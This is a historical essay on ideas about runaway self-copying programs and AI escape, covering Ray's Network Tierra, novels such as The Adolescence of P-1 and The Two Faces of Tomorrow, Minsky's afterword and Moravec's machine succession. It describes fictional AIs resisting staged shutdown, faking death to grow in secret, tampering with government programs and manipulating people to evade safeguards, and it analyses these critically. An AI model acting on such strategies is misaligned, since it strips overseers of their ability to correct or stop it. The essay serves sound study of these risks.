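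Some scientists quoted in the same article saw evolution as a possible defence. Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, suggested breeding computer programs in a laboratory full of viruses and keeping the ones that survived. Others blamed the spread of viruses on the growing uniformity of software and wanted more variety, of the kind that protects living populations from a single disease. In 2025 researchers were still suggesting that Internet software might mutate to become more varied.

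### A nature reserve on the Internet

Ray had avoided real machine code partly because he feared it might evolve into worms or viruses that kept changing and so were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data on a real computer. By 1995 he wanted to spread Tierra across the Internet. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked thousands of people to run Tierra in the background on their computers.

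On a single computer, nothing could beat a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly, and Ray hoped a network would change that. The processor time available on a network would vary as the computers' owners worked and slept. A program that could detect idle machines and move to them would have an advantage, and might follow the night around the world. Ray hoped this would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of complex animals more than 500 million years ago. People could then look for useful programs among the results, as their ancestors had found wild plants and animals to domesticate.

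Ray's plan for confinement had several parts.

- The programs would still run only on the virtual computer. They would travel between copies of Tierra as data, much as e-mail does, and the software that carried them would not evolve.
- Tierra would limit how much each program could send, so that mutants could not flood the network.
- Sun Microsystems, a computer company, hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the design.

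Ray added in *Network Tierra FAQ* that a program would have no direct access to network addresses. If it tried to move to a computer that was not taking part, Tierra would send it to the participating computer with the closest address.

These were strong precautions against evolution alone. To escape, a mutant would have had to find a flaw in Tierra's own software, with no way to sense that a real computer existed outside. The plan was weaker where people were involved. Ray wanted companies to take promising programs out of the reserve, breed them and sell them, perhaps after translating them into code that could run directly on ordinary computers. He expected sellers to "neuter" the programs first so that they could not reproduce. But anyone could collect programs from the reserve, and a careless or malicious collector could skip that step. Epstein's escape story, published the following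 month, also depended on what a person did with a copy.

The experiment never produced anything that would have seriously tested these precautions. Ray's starting program for the network had ten "cells", or parts that ran at the same time. Two copied the program, and eight sensory cells gathered information about other computers. Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* reported on a run that used 150 computers around the world. In about a year of earlier tests, evolution had always eliminated the sensory cells.

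*Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical result, a program that had lost the genes for sensing and for producing different kinds of cell. It had 256 identical copying cells, the most that Tierra allowed, and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome. After reproducing, it moved to a computer chosen more or less at random.

That simplification was partly Ray's fault. His colleague Joseph Hart found errors in the code behind the sensory system, so the programs had been discarding equipment that did not work. In a new run that began that November, after Hart's discovery, the programs kept their sensory cells. Blakeslee reported three cases in which a gene had been duplicated and the two copies had begun to differ, which biologists consider important in the evolution of complex animals. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart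 (1999) found that the programs had evolved various ways to find processor time on the network.

The gain in complexity was small. Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity* (around 2000) that the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. He also acknowledged that the original Tierra always stopped evolving eventually. He estimated that no digital organism had ever contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, while living things can have billions of base pairs of DNA. Ray still hoped that evolution might lead to artificial intelligence, but he had no evidence of whether its potential in computers was close to that of biological evolution or ten billion times smaller.

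## How did fiction picture a mind loose in a network?

Ray could not say whether evolution inside computers would ever produce intelligence, but novelists were free to assume that a program had become intelligent, or at least uncontrollable, and work out what would follow. Five works of fiction published between 1975 and 1984 contain most of the elements of Epstein's prediction, and some researchers who worked on self-copying machines had read them.

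### A worm that nobody could kill

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is set in a United States whose government controls people through a continental computer network. The hero, Nicky Haflinger, survives by rewriting his own records. Self-perpetuating programs called tapeworms are a familiar nuisance on the network. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (2019), a discussion on a Unix mailing list, quotes a passage about a tapeworm that moves to another part of the network whenever anyone enters a certain man's credit code. Killing it can take days or weeks.

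Shoch and Hupp opened their 1982 paper on the Xerox worms with Haflinger's description of his last tapeworm, which nobody can kill. If someone deactivates one segment, a copy survives on another computer, and the worm sends a duplicate head to collect it. The worm also adds to itself as it travels, so Haflinger no longer knows exactly what is in it. In another passage they quoted, an expert tells his superior that only demolishing the network would stop it.

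Brunner had already given a better reason for Epstein's sixth claim than the speed of light. His worm needs no intelligence to replace the parts it loses, and it does so inside a network that people depend on too heavily to destroy.

The Xerox worms also replaced lost segments, but Shoch and Hupp took little from Brunner except the name. Their work grew out of measurements of network performance, and they were already experimenting with programs that moved between machines when a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out the novel. They had once explained the same idea with the film *The Blob*, imagining a program that spread through a building's idle computers at night and shrank back in the morning. Stewart (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, thought he might have told them about Brunner, and remembered Brunner visiting the laboratory. Shoch and Hupp's credit to Weyer is better evidence because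 they published it at the time.

John Shoch and Jon Hupp called the worm in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* "quite beyond our current capabilities". Yet when their own worm crashed dozens of machines overnight, they pictured a scene from the novel, with workers running around the building trying to catch it. They stopped the worm by sending a message they had prepared for such an emergency. Even a worm that can survive the loss of any machine is easy to stop if the program on every machine obeys such a message. Brunner's worm is unkillable only because he didn't include one.

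Newspapers also used novels to explain real programs. In 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* described the Xerox worm as doing essentially the same thing as the bugs that bring modern society to a halt in a novel by Theodore Roszak. This was a gross exaggeration, because the worm could not take over a computer that someone was using.

In 1988 Robert Morris's mother told reporters that *The Shockwave Rider* was one of the most tattered books in her son's room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*. Brunner, who described his book as "a gunpowder trail", thought it could have opened Morris's mind but not taught him how to write a virus. Morris's father had helped to create Darwin, a 1961 game between self-copying programs that came before Core War, so Morris could easily have learned without the novel that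 programs can copy themselves.

### Did Ryan's novel anticipate later ideas?

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), which Shoch and Hupp recommended to their readers, is about a worm with a mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2012 ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarised the plot in his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. P-1 starts as a program that learns to break into unfamiliar computers and uses them to spread. It then works out how to make itself more intelligent, begins to seek resources and try to survive, and fakes its own death to grow in secret before it turns on people.

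Muehlhauser matched this behaviour with two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then developing. *Convergent instrumental goals* are aims that would help a machine achieve almost any other goal. For example, staying switched on and having more computers would help a machine whether its goal is to prove theorems or to make paperclips. A *treacherous turn* happens when a machine behaves well while it is weak, then acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed.

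The machine in the story behaves much as Bostrom describes, but the ideas match less closely. His point about instrumental goals covers machines with very different aims, and a story about one machine can only illustrate it. The machine's reasons also matter, because a worm programmed to spread and avoid detection would collect computers and hide without ever working out that this helped it do anything else.

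If a program fakes its death, people stop looking for it, whereas if it convinces them that it is good, they keep it running and may give it more power. Better searches would expose a faked death, but exposing pretended goodness requires finding out what the program is trying to do, which is much harder.

Self-improvement was not new in 1977 either, since Muehlhauser's timeline traces it to a 1959 paper by Good. The entry on Ryan also credits Brunner with introducing the self-propagating worm, although Tomlinson's version of Creeper had left copies of itself on real computers in the early 1970s. Ryan seems to have added the combination of these ideas in P-1, which improved itself and moved through a network while hiding from the people who might stop it.

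Muehlhauser was looking for early versions of ideas he already held, which makes resemblances easy to find. But he did apply some standard. When a reader suggested adding the film *The Terminator* (1984), he replied that he could not think of any important new idea in it.

### Hogan's test of the switch

James P. Hogan trained as an electronics engineer and later worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, according to Spectrum Literary Agency's *James P. Hogan*. In his novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), planners consider whether to give the Earth's main computer network much more independence, and decide to try it first on a space station. They install a system called Spartacus, program it to survive, and try to switch it off in stages.

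1. They cut the power to one of its main processing nodes. They expect Spartacus to reroute power through switches that it controls.
2. They cut the power again at a hand-operated substation, which no rerouting can get around. Spartacus could restore the node only by sending repair drones to build a bypass, and that would show that it had traced the trouble to a place in the physical world.
3. They remove the bypass every time the drones build one. If Spartacus does nothing more than repair the damage, the planners expect to win, because several thousand people can take a system apart faster than drones can mend it.
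4. They watch whether Spartacus infers that whatever keeps causing the damage must also need access to the substation, and blocks the way.
5. They cut off the system's entire power supply, leaving life support on a separate plant.

All five measures could exist on Earth, so if Spartacus defeats them, the planners will conclude that nobody could safely control such a system there. Ships outside the station would then destroy its solar receivers with missiles. The ships would also fire automatically if they lost contact.

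Hogan's scheme breaks the vague question of whether people can pull the plug into smaller ones, each tied to an ability that observers could recognise. It also shows how a machine might come to oppose people without hostility. At the fourth stage, Spartacus only has to treat them as the cause of a recurring fault. But the planners gave Spartacus its drive to survive, so they cannot learn from the test whether another system would develop one. Each round also trains Spartacus to defeat the next safeguard.

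The team in NASA's 1980 summer study asked a similar question about the simplest machine that could find and defeat a disabling mechanism. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study's chapter on replicating factories, cites "Hogan, 1979", which matches the year of this novel, but in support of a different point. The team warned there that computers that become conscious by themselves would leave people in a "totally uncontrolled experiment".

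The same chapter also took its literal-minded bulldozer driver, Private Zero, from the comic strip *Beetle Bailey*. The team asked how a lunar factory could detect "invading software 'viruses'", a year before Cohen built his first virus. They did not say where they found the word, which Benford had used in fiction in 1970.

### Vinge's forgotten guard

In *True Names*, Vernor Vinge (1981) gave his machine a motive that required no hostility. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, finished the novella in January 1980, a few months before NASA's study began. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real names from one another. One of them, the Mailman, is secretly altering the programs that the American government uses to allocate resources and interpret the law. Investigators notice only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep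 paper records. About 30 per cent of the decision programs they can check directly show tampering.

The Mailman turns out to be a program. About ten years earlier, a National Security Agency team had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. It wrote a small core program, or kernel, to live inside large systems and grow in power and awareness regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. Managers cancelled the project, perhaps because they thought of Frankenstein or feared for their own authority, but somebody apparently left a copy running. It grew until it was protecting the network from everyone, including its owners.

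The kernel resembles von Tiesenhausen's later lunar factory controller, for which staying in operation came before every other requirement. The kernel is more plausible than a machine that simply decides to seize power, but the idea that a neglected program could grow into a mind unaided is still a very large assumption.

The Mailman is also extremely slow, taking a day or two to answer a message. The hackers at first assume it is a person with poor equipment, but it needs hours of computing for a few seconds of conscious thought. This is consistent with Vinge's other figure, that the Mailman has been aware for only 15 to 20 hours over several years. If "several" means three, that is about one hour in 1,500, or 2.4 seconds of thought for each hour of computing. Ordinary fast programs carry out its plans in the meantime. The Mailman survives largely because nobody expects an intelligent machine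 to be slow, whereas Epstein expected speed to protect his machine mind.

After the hackers destroy the Mailman, one of them, an elderly woman known as Erythrina, assumes copies of the kernel remain and thinks she can deal with them one at a time. She also adapts the kernel to hold her own personality and starts moving herself into the network, where she will outlive her body. This second mind gets loose because a person altered a copy, as in Epstein's story of the commercial clone.

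Many early Internet users admired the novella, but perhaps for other reasons. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reported that Net veterans cited it as a major influence on their ideas about policy, and he listed questions about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Abbate, in *True Risks?*, credited it with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on machines more intelligent than people, Stewart Brand grouped the novella with *The Shockwave Rider* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* as an inspiration to online pioneers.

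In *Neuromancer* (1984), the law limits how intelligent a machine may become. A police force named after Turing watches every AI and destroys any that tries to make itself more intelligent. An AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, but its builders have made it unable to do so alone or to know the necessary password. It recruits criminals to do the work, and hiding the password fails because a human still knows it. Like Good's machine of 1970, Wintermute gets round its safeguards by managing people, and it does not need to copy itself.

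### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, wrote the afterword to the 1984 edition of Vinge's novella. Most of it is about the human mind, which he thought people operate through symbols without understanding how it works. But in a few paragraphs he gave an unusually complete argument about how people might lose control of a program.

Minsky began by predicting that programmers would soon stop writing out every step of a large program. People would instead express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and very capable programs would write the code. Users would welcome this because they care about what a program does and not how it works. Minsky saw three risks in programming this way.

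One was self-deception, in which people tell themselves that they know what they want and only have trouble expressing it. Minsky thought this assumed a single self with pure and consistent wishes, which nobody has. A program that understood people perfectly might therefore find no clear intention to carry out.

Another risk comes from letting a servant, whether a person or a program, choose how to reach a goal. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more ways an accident can happen, and people may not discover that it has misread their goals until it is too late to turn back. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which wishes come true in horrible ways.

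For Minsky, the "ultimate risk" was a program designed to pursue goals and to make itself steadily more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". People would want one for its power, but also to avoid working out their own desires. He suggested that a person offered three wishes might well begin by asking the genie what to wish for. With machines this powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

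*"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, which Minsky dated 1 October 1984, gives the first two risks in the opposite order, so he probably did not think that one led to the other. Both lead to the third, because people who are unsure what they want and do not oversee how a program achieves it are likely to make mistakes in its goals.

Minsky did not explain why a very small mistake would be enough. Programs often contain mistakes, and people usually find and correct them. His argument works only if the program keeps the faulty goal as it improves itself and nobody notices the fault while the program is still weak enough to correct. Both conditions are possible but uncertain, and careful early testing might catch many errors. The argument does not require the program to copy itself.

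Minsky's examples of machines that put their own goals first all came from fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots protect people from themselves. The computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) protects people from an unsuspected enemy, and Arthur C. Clarke's HAL decides that people are not up to the mission they have set. Minsky's last example was the Mailman, which he thought had motives "of its very own". But Erythrina explains that the Mailman was only doing what its designers built it to do. Her explanation fits Minsky's argument better than his own reading does, because it makes the disaster a result of careless design.

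### Stories need villains

One objection to Minsky's reliance on novels is that plots need conflict. Fiction therefore contains far more dangerous machines than safe ones, and would do so even if the real danger were negligible. Vinge knew this, and has his character Erythrina call the Mailman "the greatest cliche of the Computer Age".

Minsky later wrote a novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science-fiction author Harry Harrison. He drafted chapters about how to keep a robot from going insane, but Harrison and their editor thought the chapters would slow the story down. Minsky (1992), in *Turing Option*, recalled that he had firmly disagreed at the time but now thought they were right.

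The number of novels on the subject adds little evidence, because their authors shared a genre and watched the same technology develop. A novel's resemblance to a later event also adds little. The Los Angeles Times reported that Brunner, when asked whether another of his books had inspired a real kidnapping, answered that somebody is bound to invent the steam engine when it is "steam engine time." Novelists and programmers may have independently got the idea of worms from the computer networks of the 1970s.

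The objection works well against using the number of such stories as evidence that machines will probably turn on people, but less well against the mechanisms in these books, which depend surprisingly little on villains. Haflinger uses his worm against an oppressive government. Spartacus defends itself because people programmed it to survive, and the Mailman guards a network because that was its job. Readers can judge whether such instructions would lead a machine to resist its operators even if they believe nothing else in the plot. They cannot learn from the novels how often engineers would write such instructions, or how likely a forgotten program is to grow into a mind.

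Plots may also understate the danger, because the heroes must have a chance of winning. The Mailman goes undetected for years and then loses to two hackers. NASA's team also worried about programs that people could remove but had come to depend on, and a novelist would have much less use for those.

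## Virus, alien or offspring: what did each comparison imply?

Intelligent self-copying machines did not exist in the 1980s and 1990s, so people who wrote about them compared them to viruses, aliens or offspring. Each comparison came with assumptions about what the machines would want and how people should treat them.

| Comparison | What the machine wants | What people should do | Does it have a moral claim? |
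|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Nothing, it only spreads | Find a cure | No |
| Alien | Something of its own | Adjust to it or compete with it | Perhaps, as another intelligent species |
| Servant | What its owner wants, at least at first | Supervise it and limit its powers | Perhaps, as a slave has |
| Wildlife | To survive and reproduce | Manage its surroundings | Some, as part of nature |
| Offspring | Much of what its makers want | Bring it up well, then let go | Yes, as an heir |

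### A disease with a cure

Writers who compared runaway programs to viruses also borrowed other medical terms. *Is there a case for viruses* describes an "automated immune system" that Jeff Kephart and his colleagues at IBM were developing, which would capture a virus, analyse it and spread instructions for killing it along a network. Science Musings' *Is there life in your computer?* predicted a profession of "digital medicine". The comparison implied that a runaway program had no aims worth discussing, and that specialists could restore the computer to health by removing it.

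In practice, the viruses kept adapting to the cures. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a Wired article, describes this contest up to 1995.

1. Antivirus programs searched for fragments of known viruses.
2. Virus writers encrypted their code. The routine that decrypted it had to stay readable, so antivirus programs looked for that instead.
3. A Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger found a way for a virus to rearrange its decrypting routine each time it copied itself.
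4. Antivirus programs began looking for general patterns, and caught nearly all the rearranged copies.

Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona who had given up academic research, wrote a "Darwinian Genetic Mutation Engine" that let a virus pass a successful disguise on to its offspring. If a scanner recognises 99 per cent of all possible disguises, 100 copies out of 10,000 will escape. The scanner will also catch 99 per cent of their offspring if these get new disguises at random, but nearly all of them will escape if they inherit their parents' disguises. Ludwig published the code in a book in 1993, with tests in which his viruses easily evaded existing scanners. However, only the disguise could evolve, and people could still improve the scanner.

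The comparison with disease fails mainly because a computer virus has an author. Dibbell interviewed one who called himself Hellraiser, a former graffiti writer from New York. Hellraiser had found the Jerusalem virus on his computer, studied it for weeks, and released a version with his own tag, "SKISM-1", in place of some of the original characters. To him, viruses were "the electronic form of graffiti". He eventually stopped because he decided it was wrong to pollute other people's systems. The language of disease makes it easy to forget that people can persuade, prosecute or hire a virus writer.

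### A newcomer with plans of its own

Epstein had another reason for rejecting the comparison with a virus. He told Platt that viruses are "incredibly stupid" and "barely alive". According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he preferred a comparison with an alien intelligence that "lands here and tells us it's going to live with us", so that people have to adjust. This comparison suits a thinking machine better because an intelligent opponent, unlike a virus, might anticipate the cure. People might also be able to bargain with it.

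But Epstein's version assumes that the alien has already arrived and decided what to do. People would have had no influence over a real alien's history, but they would decide what to build into a thinking machine, how to test it and whether to release it. His own story of the commercial clone begins with the makers copying their program for sale, and they could have refused to sell it.

The team in NASA's 1980 summer study had also written of an "alien race of beings". The comparison led them to ask what people might owe such machines, and they were willing to consider emancipating the machines.

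The mathematician Nils Barricelli thought that people might fail to recognise an alien intelligence. In 1953, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he filled 512 positions in a computer's memory with numbers that could reproduce only when different numbers were present. Some of the numbers formed groups that copied themselves and repaired damage. Ten years later he argued that evolution itself might be intelligent even though none of its steps requires intelligence, just as a brain can be intelligent though no single neuron is. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, George Dyson (1997) extended the point to computers, arguing that the stupidity of individual machines does not prove that machines as a whole are unintelligent. This is true, but it isn't evidence that they are intelligent, and no observation could rule out an intelligence too strange to recognise.

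A 1990s essay in the British magazine Prospect used the alien comparison to present computers as competitors to humans. The writer described networked computers as "a rapidly evolving alien being" that nobody had designed as a whole, and predicted that within 40 years computers would control their own energy supply and the factories that made other computers. The writer argued that such a system could displace people without being conscious, just as mammals replaced the dinosaurs without first acquiring all of a dinosaur's qualities.

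The essay also explains why a machine might resist people without hating them. If engineers instruct it to repair itself, it will fix faults and also look for possible causes of future ones, including people who can interfere with it. The instruction would therefore produce something like self-defence. This answers an objection that the novelist Peter Watts later made in *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*. Watts thought that an AI without the brain structures behind human fear would not fear for its life, however intelligent it was. The machine in Prospect does not need fear, but it must be able to work out that people cause some of its faults and do something about them, abilities that an ordinary self-repairing system lacks.

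The essay's evolutionary argument is weaker. According to the essay, when two species occupy the same niche, one usually ousts the other, and computers are present wherever humans are. But dogs and wheat also live alongside people, because people look after them. Two species compete when they need the same limited resource, and computers in the 1990s depended on people to supply what they needed.

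The author had a stronger argument about switching the system off. Critics of an earlier article had said that people could simply turn it off, and the author invited readers to try switching off the Internet. Somebody has to design and install a switch before an emergency, so people must first agree that the danger exists and decide who should control the switch. The essay's own example of a runaway network is the stock market crash of 1987, but in the author's account, the damage stopped only when people shut the markets.

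### A servant cleverer than its owner

William J. Mitchell, dean of architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his comparison from the history of cities. In a passage from his book *City of Bits*, reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he discussed software agents, programs that carry out tasks for an absent owner. Just as Greek and Roman houses had slave quarters and nineteenth-century factories had slums beside them, online cities would have "programmed proletariats" living out of sight on disk drives. Mitchell asked how anyone would limit a population of agents that could easily reach billions, and how the law should treat agents whose owners were far away and perhaps unaware of what the agents were doing. He compared viruses and worms to Fagin's boys, the child thieves in *Oliver Twist*, which implies that they are a form of crime rather than a disease.

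Mitchell's main worry was "the old paradox of the slave". People want agents to be as intelligent as possible, but the more intelligent the agents become, the more their owners have to fear losing control. Mitchell did not explain why, but one reason is that the work of more intelligent agents is harder to check. An owner can easily see whether an agent has bought the right train ticket. If the agent manages a pension fund better than the owner could, the owner may be unable to judge its decisions, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

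One solution is to limit what the agent may do, however clever it is. Dibbell described Telescript, a programming language from General Magic, whose agents would travel between computers to buy, sell and exchange information for their users. They could run only inside a special program on each computer they visited, under cryptographic restrictions, and had very little freedom to copy themselves. Bill Atkinson, one of the company's founders, was anxious to distinguish them from viruses, which he said never do anything *for* you, only things *to* you. The technical difference was small, since both moved between computers and ran on other people's machines, but the agents had permission to do so.

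A clever machine servant would not necessarily rebel, although the comparison with slavery also suggests that it would. Enslaved people had lives and wishes of their own that their owners overrode, whereas a program might have no wishes beyond its task, and greater intelligence would then only make it better at that task. It could still misunderstand the task, as Minsky feared, and a more capable program could do more damage before anyone noticed. If programs did have interests of their own, keeping them as servants could still be wrong even if they obeyed perfectly, just as slavery is wrong even when the enslaved person obeys.

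### Wildlife that nobody directs

Dibbell wanted people to think of self-copying programs as wildlife. He expected the Net to become "an ecology of computing machines", too large and decentralised to run centrally, and thought free-ranging programs that copied themselves could coordinate its spare computing power. His chief example was Ray's plan for a nature reserve of evolving programs. Danny Hillis, whose company had supported Ray's work, expected the main obstacle to be political. He doubted that people would give up even wasted processor time to programs that served only their own ends.

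Dibbell thought that people should overcome this reluctance. He argued that wild programs would fill the network "whether we fill it deliberately or not", so it was better to cultivate useful ones. The artificial-life researcher Chris Langton told him, "We're just going to have to live with them." But Ray's programs ran only inside the virtual computer Tierra. This confinement made the reserve safe, but it also meant that the programs could not have crowded out viruses, which ran on ordinary machines.

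A beehive or a rain forest adapts and repairs itself without anyone in charge. In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, argued that engineers who wanted machines to do the same would have to give up some of their control over them, much as parents eventually do with their children.

A designer who specifies every step cannot also expect to be surprised by a better solution, and Ray did not plan the parasites that appeared in Tierra. But he could stop Tierra whenever he liked. People can stop directing how a system works and still keep the ability to shut it down, although shutting it down may become harder as the system spreads.

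The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, described wildlife that would be much harder to live with. Interviewed by Platt for *Superhumanism* (Wired, 1995), he imagined companies moving robot factories into space, where raw materials are plentiful and regulations few. A small colony of robots could build everything else, including more robots. If the parent company went out of business, nobody would supervise its factories, but the robots would still have their programmed drive to compete. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", and in his scenario it arises from a bankruptcy rather than the release of a weapon or a laboratory mistake.

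Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) also considered wild programs that have no intelligence. One passage suggests why there is no sign of extraterrestrials, a question that had puzzled Tipler. The galaxy might contain messages that lie dormant until an inexperienced civilisation receives one and follows its instructions. That civilisation would then make vast numbers of copies of the message and be destroyed in the process. The message is a virus whose host does the copying, so it could destroy intelligent beings without being intelligent itself. Moravec offered this as speculation, and it requires a message that works on a civilisation its senders knew nothing about.

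### Children who inherit everything

Moravec's preferred comparison was offspring, as the title of *Mind Children* shows. Moravec wrote there that machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn" but would mature within a century into something as complex as ourselves, and later into something greater. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) described learning as a faster kind of evolution than the changes in DNA that made it possible. Culture had already moved much of human knowledge out of our genes and into books and computers. Moravec predicted that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that culture would no longer need people, and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

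Moravec had already given his reasons in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), an essay he wrote at Stanford. The essay, the later book and the interview together make an argument with six premises.

1. Machines will match people at everything and then surpass them.
2. They will compete with people for the same resources and win.
3. No country can afford to stop developing them.
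4. If the whole human race gave up progress, it would eventually die out anyway.
5. The machines will preserve what people value.
6. Being replaced by them is like being replaced by one's children.

Moravec used estimates of computing power to predict that machines would surpass people. In 1978 he estimated that a brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which made it about a million times as powerful as a typical research computer. He expected truly smart machines by 2010, but by 1995 he had moved the date to 2040. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a reader's report on the book's manuscript, the computer scientist John McCarthy complained that some of its ideas for future hardware involved wishful thinking.

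Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, raised the deeper objection that Moravec should have addressed whether a machine can have a mind, the central dispute in the field. Moravec first put quotation marks around a robot's "pleasure" and "pain", meaning signals that encourage or interrupt an activity, then dropped the marks and wrote as if the robot felt what people feel. Leaving out that question does little harm to the prediction that machines will replace people at work, since a machine needs only to do the job, but it matters much more to the claim that they would be worthy heirs.

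In 1978 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines, "however benevolent, threaten our existence" because they could live in our ecological niche. He expected them to win the competition because they would cost less to make and maintain, and could work tirelessly in places where people need elaborate protection. Landing the Viking probes on Mars had cost $1 billion, while the Apollo programme had spent $40 billion putting people on the Moon.

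But cheaper labour alone does not remove the people who own the machines. Moravec told Platt that a tax on fully automated companies could give everyone an income for life. When Platt objected that robot-run companies might cheat, Moravec proposed police measures and antitrust laws, and agreed that the arrangement was unstable. The outcome, at least on Earth, would depend on whether those laws remained effective.

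Moravec argued that if the United States halted technological development alone, it would fall to the Soviet military or lose out to its trading partners. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but not to a treaty that rivals also keep. He was also inconsistent about how much people could do. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", yet he called designing the machines and their laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

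Moravec argued that giving up progress means extinction, because a deadly virus, an asteroid, an invasion from the stars or some other disaster would eventually come. He was right that a species confined to one planet will probably meet something it cannot survive, but this does not justify hurrying. If an asteroid as destructive as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes once every 100 million years, waiting another century to make intelligent machines safer adds a risk of about one in a million. A new disease could come much sooner, but people can develop vaccines without building machines that replace them.

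Moravec wrote in 1978 that a machine civilisation would "certainly" take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes. In Platt's account, this is because future machines will develop from human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA. Moravec thought the machines would study us as we study the origins of life, and might recreate our whole civilisation in a simulation.

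His own wildlife story gives a reason to doubt this, because once the machines compete in space without supervision, those that spend resources on their makers' values may lose to those that don't. Fehlinger (2001), in *Disquieting transhumanism*, collected passages from Moravec's later book *Robot* in which this world has become openly dangerous. Beings that fall behind are likely to be "eaten", and people who stay too long on Earth may share their fate. Being remembered is also a poor substitute for being alive. The machines might be interested in people without protecting them, just as biologists are fascinated by early bacteria but don't arrange the world for the bacteria's benefit.

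Leithauser doubted that human values would survive even if the machines tried to preserve them. Much of art depends on people sharing uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death, and beings that never die might not understand it. He suggested that people who made themselves immortal might make themselves extinct at that same moment.

**Machines are like children.** Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. This is the weakest premise because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and their children do not prevent other people from having children. Moravec's machines would replace human children as well as their parents. He did not expect humanity to last long once the machines in space wanted the Earth, although he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless".

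He may not have found the comparison entirely satisfying himself, because the 1978 essay also describes a way for people to survive as programs, which nobody would need if having machine heirs were as good as surviving. It is meant for people who "don't take kindly to being upstaged by our creations". A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain, a small clump of neurons at a time, with a computer program that behaved in the same way. The patient could press a button to compare each replacement with the original. At the end the person would be a program, able to think faster, make copies and travel by laser.

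### Why some people welcomed it

Moravec's optimism makes more sense given his view that a person is a pattern of information, not the matter that carries it. If so, people can survive in a computer, and a culture can survive in machines after the humans who created it are gone. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox took a similar view in *Beyond Humanity*. In a passage that opens The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, they wrote that a better competitor would crowd people out, but that this would end only humanity's physical existence as a biological life form.

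People who value intelligence or culture wherever it exists can see such a succession as progress, but those who care about the particular people it would displace can accept all of Moravec's forecasts and still be appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a review, the mathematician Roger Penrose twice described Moravec's ideas as "horrific".

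Farmer and Belin had a more modest reason for welcoming successors. They compared the belief that humans must remain dominant with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and wrote that shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". Their argument is a good reason to consider other minds' interests, but not to create minds that would displace us.

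The language of biology made all this easier to accept. When a company replaces its workers with machines, people can ask who made the decision and whether it was fair, but there seems to be nobody to ask when "evolution" replaces one species with another. Moravec told Platt that progress, like natural evolution, is inflicted on people, although his examples were robots that companies would design and customers would buy. In *Information Technology Symposium*, the published discussion from a symposium in 2000, a speaker notices the same habit in the study of memes, which treats ideas as if they were living things that copy themselves from brain to brain. The speaker says that researchers in the field ask whether an idea survives, not whether it is justified.

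The literary scholar Katherine Hayles studied how stories and metaphors make computer code seem alive. Descriptions of Tierra show this effect. When one program runs copying instructions stored in another part of memory, writing that a parasite "steals" its host's copying routine implies that the program has an interest in what happens. Hayles also described a new wave of research whose followers wanted systems that would do more than organise themselves and would "leap outward into the new". The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who did fieldwork among artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s, argued in *Silicon Second Nature* (1998) that they built their own culture's ideas about families, competition and creation into their programs, then took those ideas for facts of nature when they found them there.

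The biology still has some use despite such criticism. Ray's training as an ecologist helped him to recognise parasites when they appeared, and the parasites affected the other programs whatever anyone called them. A comparison that explains how programs spread becomes a problem when it also seems to settle whether people should let them spread.

### The comparisons in the 2020s

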